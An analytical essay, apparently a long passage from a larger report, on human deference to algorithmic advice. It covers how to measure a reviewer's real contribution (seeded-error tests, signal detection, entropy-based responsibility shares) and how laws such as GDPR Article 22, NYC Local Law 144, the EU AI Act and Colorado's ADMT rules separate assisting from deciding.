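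That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study observed ordinary practice and did not assign anyone to use AI. The number of procedures had also risen, and eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* mentions fatigue as an alternative explanation. If the loss of skill is real, each year of following the system leaves doctors less able to see when it's wrong, which can lead them to defer to it even more.

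### What the countermeasures achieved

Making people decide before they see the advice is the most studied remedy, and it had looked promising until Schlicker's trial. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced over-reliance on wrong advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't force them to think, which makes the remedy harder to sell. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. So deciding first may mainly make people stick to their own view, which helps if their view is better than the machine's. It also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the recommendation, which is useful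 even when accuracy doesn't improve.

Explaining a recommendation helps less than designers tend to expect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study led by Sarah Jabbour in the medical journal JAMA, in which a deliberately biased AI cut clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss only to about 9 points. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants making parole decisions agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference well within chance. That measure counts agreement with both right and wrong advice, so it could miss an improvement if people rejected more bad advice and accepted more good advice.

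Explanations do seem to reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easy compared with doing the task alone, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the finding. For example, a route marked through a maze is easy to check because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. This makes it "hard" evidence in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Training has a mixed record. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for those whose advice contained no errors. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because anyone who takes advice will do worse when the advice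 is worse and there was no comparison group of untrained doctors. Feedback may not be enough either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

A different approach is to stop giving advice where it is likely to do harm. A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that for some kind of case a person is right with probability h unaided, the system is right with probability p, and the person adopts the system's answer with probability c, regardless of whether their own answer was right. Showing the advice then changes the person's accuracy by

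c · (p − h)

In an invented example, c is 0.5. On easy cases the person is right 95% of the time and the system 90%, so showing the advice lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. On hard cases the person is right 60% of the time and the system 80%, so showing it raises accuracy by 10 points. If half the cases are easy, advising on all of them raises average accuracy by 3.75 points, while advising only on the hard ones raises it by 5, even though the system and the person's willingness to follow it are the same.

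In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) treat a recommendation as something that affects a decision, as a drug affects a patient, and ask when the effect is good. Answering this requires data on what people choose without a recommendation, which most vendors don't collect. In an online experiment that simulated hiring, people did best with an algorithm that made recommendations only where they were likely to choose wrongly.

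The participants were making pretend hires, and a short experiment might not reveal one weakness of the method. Once staff learn that the system gives advice only when they are likely to be wrong, they may take the absence of advice as approval. That would replace some errors of commission with errors of omission. The designer also has to predict where people go wrong, and if people's skills decline as they use the system, earlier predictions will be out of date.

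### Trait or working conditions

The argument that deference is a fixed trait rests on how widely researchers have found it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. The most experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Schlicker's participants could replay every recording as often as they liked, and still gave the AI's wrong answer in 42% of the last ten cases, though they would have got some of those wrong unaided.

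A trait that people share can't explain why their behaviour differs so much between places or over time. Polish job centres used the same software across the country. According to AlgorithmWatch, its result was in effect final in many offices, while in others it was one part of a broader diagnosis. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same job centres, identifies four kinds of influence on how well caseworkers oversee such a system: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. Kentucky's judges presumably had much the same psychology in the year after the reform as a few years later, when its effect had faded.

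Nearly everyone seems somewhat inclined to defer, and working conditions probably determine whether this affects a few cases or almost all of them. The evidence on working conditions is weak, because the field studies compare workplaces that differ in many ways at once, and researchers rarely get to assign caseloads or penalties at random. Still, differences in character can't plausibly explain the gap between Allegheny's screeners and Cigna's doctors. The screeners could check the score against a caller's account, while the doctors had 1.2 seconds per case and did not open the file. An employer who sets such a pace largely determines how often the staff will disagree with the software.

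## Measuring how much the human contributed

The agreement rate is the easiest figure for an employer to collect, but it is nearly useless as evidence of what a reviewer did. Suppose a system and a reviewer judge the same yes/no cases, each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801) or both are wrong (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), which is about 98% of cases. A reviewer who approves everything unread agrees in 100% of cases, but could also reach 98% by rejecting one recommendation in 50 at random to avoid looking lazy.

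Knowing how accurate the system is doesn't help much either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final answers are all correct if they override it only when it is wrong, but only 33.3% are correct if they override it only when it is right.

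### Planting wrong recommendations

The careful reviewer and the one who approves everything differ most when the system is wrong. With a 99% accurate system, that happens about 10 times in 1,000 cases, and usually nobody knows which 10. In a seeded-error test, the tester creates more such cases by inserting wrong recommendations, then checks whether the reviewer catches them. Out of 50 inserted errors, the careful reviewer should override 49 or 50, the random rejecter about one, and the reviewer who approves everything none. This applies the causal criterion directly, because the tester changes the system's output and sees whether the outcome changes. Airports run such tests continuously, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

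Fifty planted errors are enough to show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, but not to rank two decent reviewers. A reviewer who catches 40 of them could have a true catch rate from about 67% to 89%. The software also has to block any planted error the reviewer approves, or a real applicant will be rejected because of the test.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran AI review tools on them. The best tool caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every tool missed were all deletions of information. People are likely to miss omissions too, since finding one means redoing the work, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues about legal drafting. A test for the hiring manager would therefore have to leave a strong applicant off the shortlist. A manager who never opens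 the full list will fail it, however carefully he reads the ten shortlisted files.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. Adding 50 to a set of 1,000 cases raises a 1% error rate to about 6%. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checking financial drafts looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. If people do the same, the test measures reviewers who are more alert than usual. An employer who keeps the test running all year might welcome the extra alertness.

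A low score for catching bad recommendations doesn't show who is at fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces, too little time, inattention and lack of training among the things that stop people noticing problems. A reviewer can get a perfect score by overriding everything, so a fair test must also count how often they reject good recommendations.

### Telling good advice from bad

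Signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well someone distinguishes a real signal from noise, can handle both kinds of mistake. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to a person who forms an answer, sees the AI's answer, and may then switch. They assume that nobody switches when the two already agree. The probability that the final answer is right is then

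joint accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

pH is the probability that the person is right unaided, and pAI is the probability that the AI is right. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person adopts correct advice that contradicts their own answer. The false alarm rate, FAR, is how often they adopt wrong advice that contradicts it. The first term covers cases where both start out right. The second covers cases where the person is right and resists wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice.

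With pH = 0.8, pAI = 0.9, HR = 0.7 and FAR = 0.3, the terms are 0.72, 0.056 and 0.126, which sum to 0.902. Someone who always accepts the advice has HR = FAR = 1 and scores 0.90. The reviewer's effort therefore yields two more right answers in 1,000 cases. The table adds two reviewers with the same unaided ability and shows what each would score on 50 planted errors of ordinary difficulty.

| Reviewer | HR | FAR | Joint accuracy | Agreement rate | Planted errors overridden |
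|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 74% | 40 of 50 |
| Selective | 0.7 | 0.3 | 90.2% | 89% | 28 of 50 |
| Selective, follows more readily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 91.4% | 95% | 16 of 50 |
| Always accepts | 1 | 1 | 90.0% | 100% | 0 of 50 |

A seeded-error test plants mistakes in a system's advice to measure whether the person can depart from that advice. This helps establish who made the decision, but it is a poor guide to whether the person improves the results, because the reviewer who catches the most planted errors can still make the worst decisions.

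The two selective reviewers are about equally good at telling good advice from bad. Discrimination ability, written d′, is z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 1.05 for the first reviewer and 1.03 for the second. They differ in response bias, their general willingness to take advice. The second is more willing, and does better because the AI is right more often than the reviewers are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the loss from relying on a system too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. An employer can change how much people rely on a system with an instruction, but it is harder to improve their ability to tell cases apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), extra detail and explanations changed how often people followed a 75% accurate AI,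 but not how well they separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one.

### Asking a second person instead

Since people are poor judges of advice, Berger and colleagues considered having a person and the AI answer separately instead. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This amounts to a majority vote of three. In the example above, if errors are independent, this method would be right 92.8% of the time and would need the second person in 26% of cases.

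They compared the two arrangements on 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. Separate answers did better in all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. The second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI also explained its advice, separate answers still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

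When correct advice contradicted their own answer, people adopted it 34% of the time, whereas the second person, answering unaided, reached the correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person got it right 47% of the time. If human and machine errors were independent, the second person would have been equally accurate in both situations. The drop from 71% to 47% suggests that people and machines tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so real errors are probably harder to catch than errors planted in randomly chosen cases.

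Berger and colleagues built the votes from judgments that people had already made, so the tie-breakers did not know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed. In an office, the tie-breaker would know this and might guess which answer came from the machine. Still, at least one person reached every final answer without seeing the machine's, so nobody has to infer whether the reviewer was deferring to it.

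### The part the machine doesn't explain

Another approach puts a number on the human's share of the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define it as

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is what finally happens and Y is what the machine produced. H is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits as in the earlier comparison of a shortlist with the choice made from it. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The share is 0 if the output always predicts what happens and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all.

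Suppose a system recommends approving half of all loan applications and refusing the other half, and a loan officer departs from one recommendation in ten of each kind. Before anyone sees the recommendation, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit. Afterwards the uncertainty is

−0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the officer's share is 47%. That is more than the 10% of cases overridden, because a small chance of an override leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If the officer departs from one in 50, the share is 14%.

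The formula has the same weakness as the agreement rate. The careful reviewer and the random rejecter from the start of this section both agree with the system 98% of the time, so with balanced recommendations both score 14%. An officer who ignored the files and flipped a coin would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of the recommendation would score 0. Douer and Meyer assume there is no random noise in the human or the machine, so they treat whatever the machine doesn't explain as a real human contribution, but an auditor can't make that assumption.

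The formula also credits the machine with everything both parties would have worked out. Someone who reads every file and independently reaches the system's answer has almost no share, just like someone who never opens a file. If we knew the careful reader's own answers and measured what the machine added, the machine's share would be tiny too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the common part "information overlap", the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. A low human share can therefore mean that the person deferred to the machine or that they reached the same answer independently.

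Douer and Meyer measure the human's share from past cases and also calculate what it would be for a perfectly rational person, given how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. When the machine's sensitivity (d′) for this task is more than double the person's, the calculated share falls below 20%. If time pressure plays no part, this share is the same whether the person must authorise each action or can only stop it. Real people respond to defaults, so their measured shares could differ between the two arrangements.

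Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared calculated shares with what people did. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified it. They varied the difficulty so that a student working alone could expect to get at best about 69% or 87% of items right. Each student used two systems, one with each of these accuracies.

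| Student alone | System alone | Calculated human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The students' calculated contribution to the decisions was close to their actual contribution, except when weak students had a strong system. Those students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, and would have done better by following the system's light every time.

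In a second experiment, 30 weak students used the strong system, this time set to flag almost anything suspicious. It caught 99.6% of defective items and also flagged 65% of sound ones. The calculated share rose from 12% to 73% and the measured share from 43% to 85%. The system distinguished defective items from sound ones as well as before, but its new setting weighted missed defects and false alarms differently than the students did, so they had good reason to rely on it less.

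Students also rated their own contribution. Across the six groups in the two experiments, average ratings had a 0.94 correlation with the measured shares. But six averages can hide large differences between individuals, and the ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on what they had done. An employee's own account is therefore weak evidence of how much they contributed.

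### A tank of milk

The human's calculated share can be exactly zero in a real job. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and needs flushing. About once a month, a faulty sensor raises the alert for a tank that still holds milk. Flushing that tank wastes about 5,040 shekels, while walking over to check an empty one costs about 750. The alerts are so reliable that even when the operator believes the tank still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. In that case, obeying the alert has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. Since the operator should always obey, the alert alone determines the action and the human share is 0.

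The researchers then asked five members of staff about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator thought obeying the alert had been mostly correct, while the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager blamed the operator. Five opinions prove little, but the supervisor made a good point: in the story he had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called him. The calculation compares only flushing with a 15-minute check, so it leaves out the phone call, which would have been far cheaper. A calculated human share of zero can therefore be wrong if the calculation omits something the human could have done.

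The share is also an average over many cases and can't be computed for one past decision. For single cases, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures: how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and how reasonable the choice was given that information. In one example, the probability of a problem is 72% given the alarm alone, 1% given the operator's own observation alone, and 8% given both. By the first measure, the operator supplied 79% of the information. By the second, ignoring the alarm was fully reasonable, even though the problem turned out to be real. The calculation requires knowing what the operator observed, which few workplaces record.

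### Records that help, and how people fake them

The most useful record is the reviewer's own answer, saved before the system shows its output. Without it, nobody can calculate HR and FAR, because a final "approve" looks the same whether the reviewer already agreed or deferred to the system. A bored reviewer can enter "approve" every time or get a chatbot to write a plausible first opinion. An auditor can catch the first by checking whether the early answers are more accurate than a constant guess. The second is harder to detect, and it would replace one machine's judgement with another's. Recording a first answer also roughly doubles the reading, and the hiring manager can't enter an opinion on the 190 applicants he never sees.

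Time per case can show that a reviewer did not read a file, but not that they did. A 2,000-word file takes about eight minutes to read, so an approval after two seconds shows that nobody read it. An approval after ten minutes shows only that the file was open for that long. If the employer sets a minimum time, reviewers can leave the file open while they answer email.

A log of which documents the reviewer opened measures their work more directly. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI model checked a draft that might contain one wrong figure by looking up lines in company accounts. With one lookup it caught a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught all of them. In a follow-up test, the model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. People are less dependable, since they can open the right page and miss the figure. They can also click through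 every attachment without reading any, and the software may already have chosen which attachments to offer.

Employers can manipulate the records too. To show that staff exercise judgement, an employer can set a target for overrides, which leads honest reviewers to reject recommendations at random. An employer that runs its own seeded-error test can plant obvious errors, such as recommending a forklift driver for a surgeon's post. An outside tester who picks the errors and the dates would make this harder, at some expense. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes ways to check the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the logs exist, but finding out whether the review behind them changes anything takes something like a seeded-error test.

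### How large a share is enough

None of these measures includes a threshold for sufficient human contribution. Whether 14% is too little or 47% is enough is a judgement about what human involvement is for. The share depends on the mix of cases as well as on the person, and because it is an average, it treats all overrides alike. A doctor who overrides the system once in 50 cases, always because a patient has told her something that isn't in the file, can have the same share as one who overrides it once in 50 by clicking the wrong button.

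A low human share isn't obviously bad when the machine is better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations adopt AI to overcome people's imperfections and then appoint the same people to oversee it. The weak students with the strong system would have made fewer mistakes if they had contributed nothing. Douer and Meyer conclude from their 2018 model that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that people may be blamed for outcomes they hardly influenced.

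That argument is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake and how bad each kind is, as with the factory's milk. In the second student experiment, the system that flagged almost everything distinguished defective items from sound ones as well as the other did, but whoever set it had decided that passing a defective item was far worse than scrapping a sound one. In lending, the same setting determines how many reliable borrowers a bank turns away to avoid one default. A loan officer who rightly trusts the system's predictions may still disagree with that trade-off, and an officer whose share is near zero has no effect on it in individual cases. The bank's managers could set the trade-off themselves, but the officers' agreement rates and logs wouldn't record that decision.

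## Where laws draw the line between assisting and deciding

Legislators have had to choose a threshold anyway. Most of their tests depend on either what the person did with the output or how far the output shaped the result, and the choice matters in the vacancy example. Suppose the employer is a private company that buys its scoring software from a vendor. One manager clicks "approve" on the recommended applicant after two seconds. Another reads all ten shortlisted files and interviews all ten applicants before choosing. In both cases, the software has already turned away 190 applicants whose files nobody opened.

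### Tests of what the human did

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must generally also let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Read literally, the word "solely" would exclude any process in which a person clicks "approve".

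Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In its 2018 *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities, wrote that organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

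Under this guidance, Article 22 covers the manager who clicks after two seconds but not the one who reads ten files. The 190 rejected applicants are a harder case. Binns and Veale (2021) pointed out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that the article is hard to apply to multi-stage processes, where software may settle some people's cases before a human sees the rest. A human made the decision if the hire is the only one, but if each rejection also counts, software alone made 190 decisions. The GDPR's preamble supports counting each rejection, since it gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

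Courts can make an organisation prove that its human review was real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's fraud signals. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge.

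The UK has since put the regulators' idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also now lets organisations make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the GDPR's exceptions, as long as they inform the person and let them object, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

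California's rules define human involvement in more detail. They apply only to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, reviewers count as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The manager who clicks after two seconds does not count as involved, because he analyses nothing. The careful manager does, if she understands what the scores mean. Nobody reviewed the 190, so the rules probably cover their rejections.

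An earlier draft, which California's privacy agency proposed in November 2024, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including any score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. It would have covered a score that a careful manager reviewed but weighed heavily. Businesses objected, and the agency dropped the phrase in 2025. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the final rules apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million a year, handle personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

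All of these tests can classify a reviewer who defers to the AI as a decision-maker. The participants in Schlicker's heart-sound trial would easily have satisfied California's three conditions, but they often gave the AI's wrong answer. The conditions rule out reviewers who could not have decided for themselves, but a reviewer who meets them may still have adopted the output because the system gave it.

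### Tests of what the output did

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

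In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges relied on the German court's finding that lenders refused in almost all cases when the score was low. They also worried that the law could be circumvented if the score counted only as preparation. The credit agency, SCHUFA, would then have decided nothing and would not owe the woman it scored the explanation required for an automated decision. The lender would owe her one if its own decision was automated, but lenders usually can't explain a score that somebody else calculated. In 2025, in the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, the court held that people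 subject to automated decisions can demand an understandable account of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

Critics of the 2023 judgment note that it sets no threshold for "strongly" and makes the legal status of a company's product depend on what its customers do. A score counts as a decision if the bank always follows it, but only as information if the bank weighs it against salary and savings, and the agency may not know which bank does what. Critics also argue that the court didn't need to extend the word "decision" to the agency, because a lender that always follows the score already fails the regulators' guidance. That is true, but without that extension the applicant would still have to ask for an explanation from a lender that has none.

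The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning applies easily to the vacancy. An employer who reads only the ten files with the highest scores draws strongly on the scores, so the vendor has probably made an automated decision about each of the other 190 applicants. The same may not hold for the ten, because the careful manager might have given the scores little weight when choosing among them. Applying the causal criterion to each step separately gives a clearer answer for the 190 than the guidance does.

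New York City's Local Law 144 draws the line by how much weight an employer gives to software's output. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies when an employer uses a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer who uses covered software must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

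Comparing weights produces odd results. The law applies if a score counts for 30% and seven other criteria count for 10% each, but not if the score counts for 40% and an interview for 41%. If the two count equally, the law doesn't apply, since neither outweighs the other. A manager who weighs the criteria in her head has no percentages, so her employer can choose a description that avoids the audit. The shortlist is easier to classify. "Employment decision" includes screening, and the software was the only factor in rejecting the 190, so the law covers it.

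Few employers appear to comply. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the employers that published neither were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A test that depends on weights known only to the employer is difficult to enforce from outside.

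The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also either perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, check for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or perform a preparatory task. Converting CVs into a standard format would probably qualify.

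The Act's exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's performance at work, so a system that scores the 200 applicants for the vacancy is high-risk however carefully the manager reviews them. This rule avoids disputes about how much a system influences a decision, though a vendor still has to decide whether a borderline product profiles anyone. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

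### Whether the user could check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if its design meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision. The fourth condition, the most relevant here, is that it must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

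The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in its guidance that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the data and logic behind a recommendation and how well the developer validated it. It should also flag missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for exemption from device rules, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally expected software to offer a list of options. Under the January 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

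An inspector can apply this test before anyone uses the product, without logs or timings. By analogy, hiring software that showed the licence, test result and reference behind each recommendation would count as advice, but a trained model's ranking alone would not. The test's weakness is that it would give the same answer for both managers, because it depends on whether they can check a recommendation, not whether they do. In Jabbour's study, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI.

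### Colorado's two conditions

Colorado looks first at the AI system's output, then lets the employer respond with evidence about the human involved. The state's 2024 AI act covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Bias* gives the act's definition of that term as a factor generated by an AI system that assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome. The act never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, usually called the ADMT Act after its term "automated decision-making technology".

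The new Act covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare. To do so, the output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. The word "constraining" explicitly covers pre-selecting options.

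A human's approval does not take the software outside the Act, which has no "categorical human-review exception", according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Colorado uses human review mainly as a remedy, which a rejected applicant can request and the employer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must "not default to the system output". That last requirement comes close to banning deference to the system, and California's three-part test has no equivalent.

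The Act left the meaning of "non-de minimis" for the state's lawyers to clarify. At first they proposed two alternative standards, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026). Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it isn't substantial, which may be the case when independent factors played a significantly larger role.

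For example, the careful manager might base her choice mostly on interviews and let a high score sway her slightly towards Applicant 14. Standard 1 would cover the software, because a score that tips a close choice has more than a trifling effect. Standard 2 probably would not, because the interviews played a much larger role. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that employers would find it easier to escape the Act under Standard 2. The Department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, after reviewing more than sixty comments.

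### The presumption and how to rebut it

Nobody outside the firm can see how much a score influenced a manager, so the Department wrote a presumption, which in the August text was the same under both standards. Unless the employer shows otherwise, an output is presumed to materially influence a decision if it constrains the options, sets a threshold or produces something like a rank, score or recommendation. The presumption applies only if the output also pertains to the individual and is consistent with the outcome, and if the decision-maker reviewed it or the employer used it to screen the information the decision-maker saw.

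The sharpest objection was to letting a match between the tool's conclusion and the outcome trigger the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". Because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion independently, Crenshaw argued that the rule "penalizes accuracy" and gives employers less reason to pay for human review.

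He is right that a match with the system's output proves very little, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system agrees with it almost as often as someone who approves everything unread. The match is therefore a weak filter, but it isn't unfair to the careful reviewer because it doesn't settle the case, and she can then produce her notes. Only the employer can create that evidence, so applicants would have nothing to show if the rule required them to prove the system's influence. The rule still gives employers a reason to review properly, since a real review rebuts the presumption.

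The Department adopted final wording on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes Rule 6.2, under which the presumption arises when the software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds two other triggers: using the output to filter or narrow the information considered, and using it to decide without meaningful human involvement. Neither account lists a match between the output and the decision as a condition. If the Department did drop that condition, an employer who reviews a score now triggers the presumption whether or not the decision matches it, however careful the review.

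The adopted rules include a hiring example very close to the case of the careful manager. The manager in the example reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. Rule 6.3 presumes that the scores materially influenced her decision because she saw them while making it, but she can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she cannot rebut it.

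Staney lists as evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority to conduct her own review, and the expertise to understand the subject. An employer can also show that its decision was not consistent with the output. The time requirement matters most for high-volume work. No employer could meet it at 1.2 seconds a case, the pace ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. A bare statement that a human made the final call is not enough, just as a recital of "careful consideration" was not enough in the stockyards case.

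Most of this evidence concerns whether the manager was able to decide. Standard 1 named an independent judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. That record is the best available evidence of whether the decision-maker deferred to the output, so dropping it from the named examples was a loss. An employer can still offer such a record, since Crenshaw reports that the October draft accepted other evidence made at the time of the decision.

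The presumption arises for the 190 rejected applicants because the software narrowed what the manager saw. She can't rebut it by showing that she reviewed their files, because she never opened them. The Act can therefore cover everyone below the cut-off but not the nine people she interviewed and turned down for the same vacancy. No other test described here addresses pre-selection as directly.

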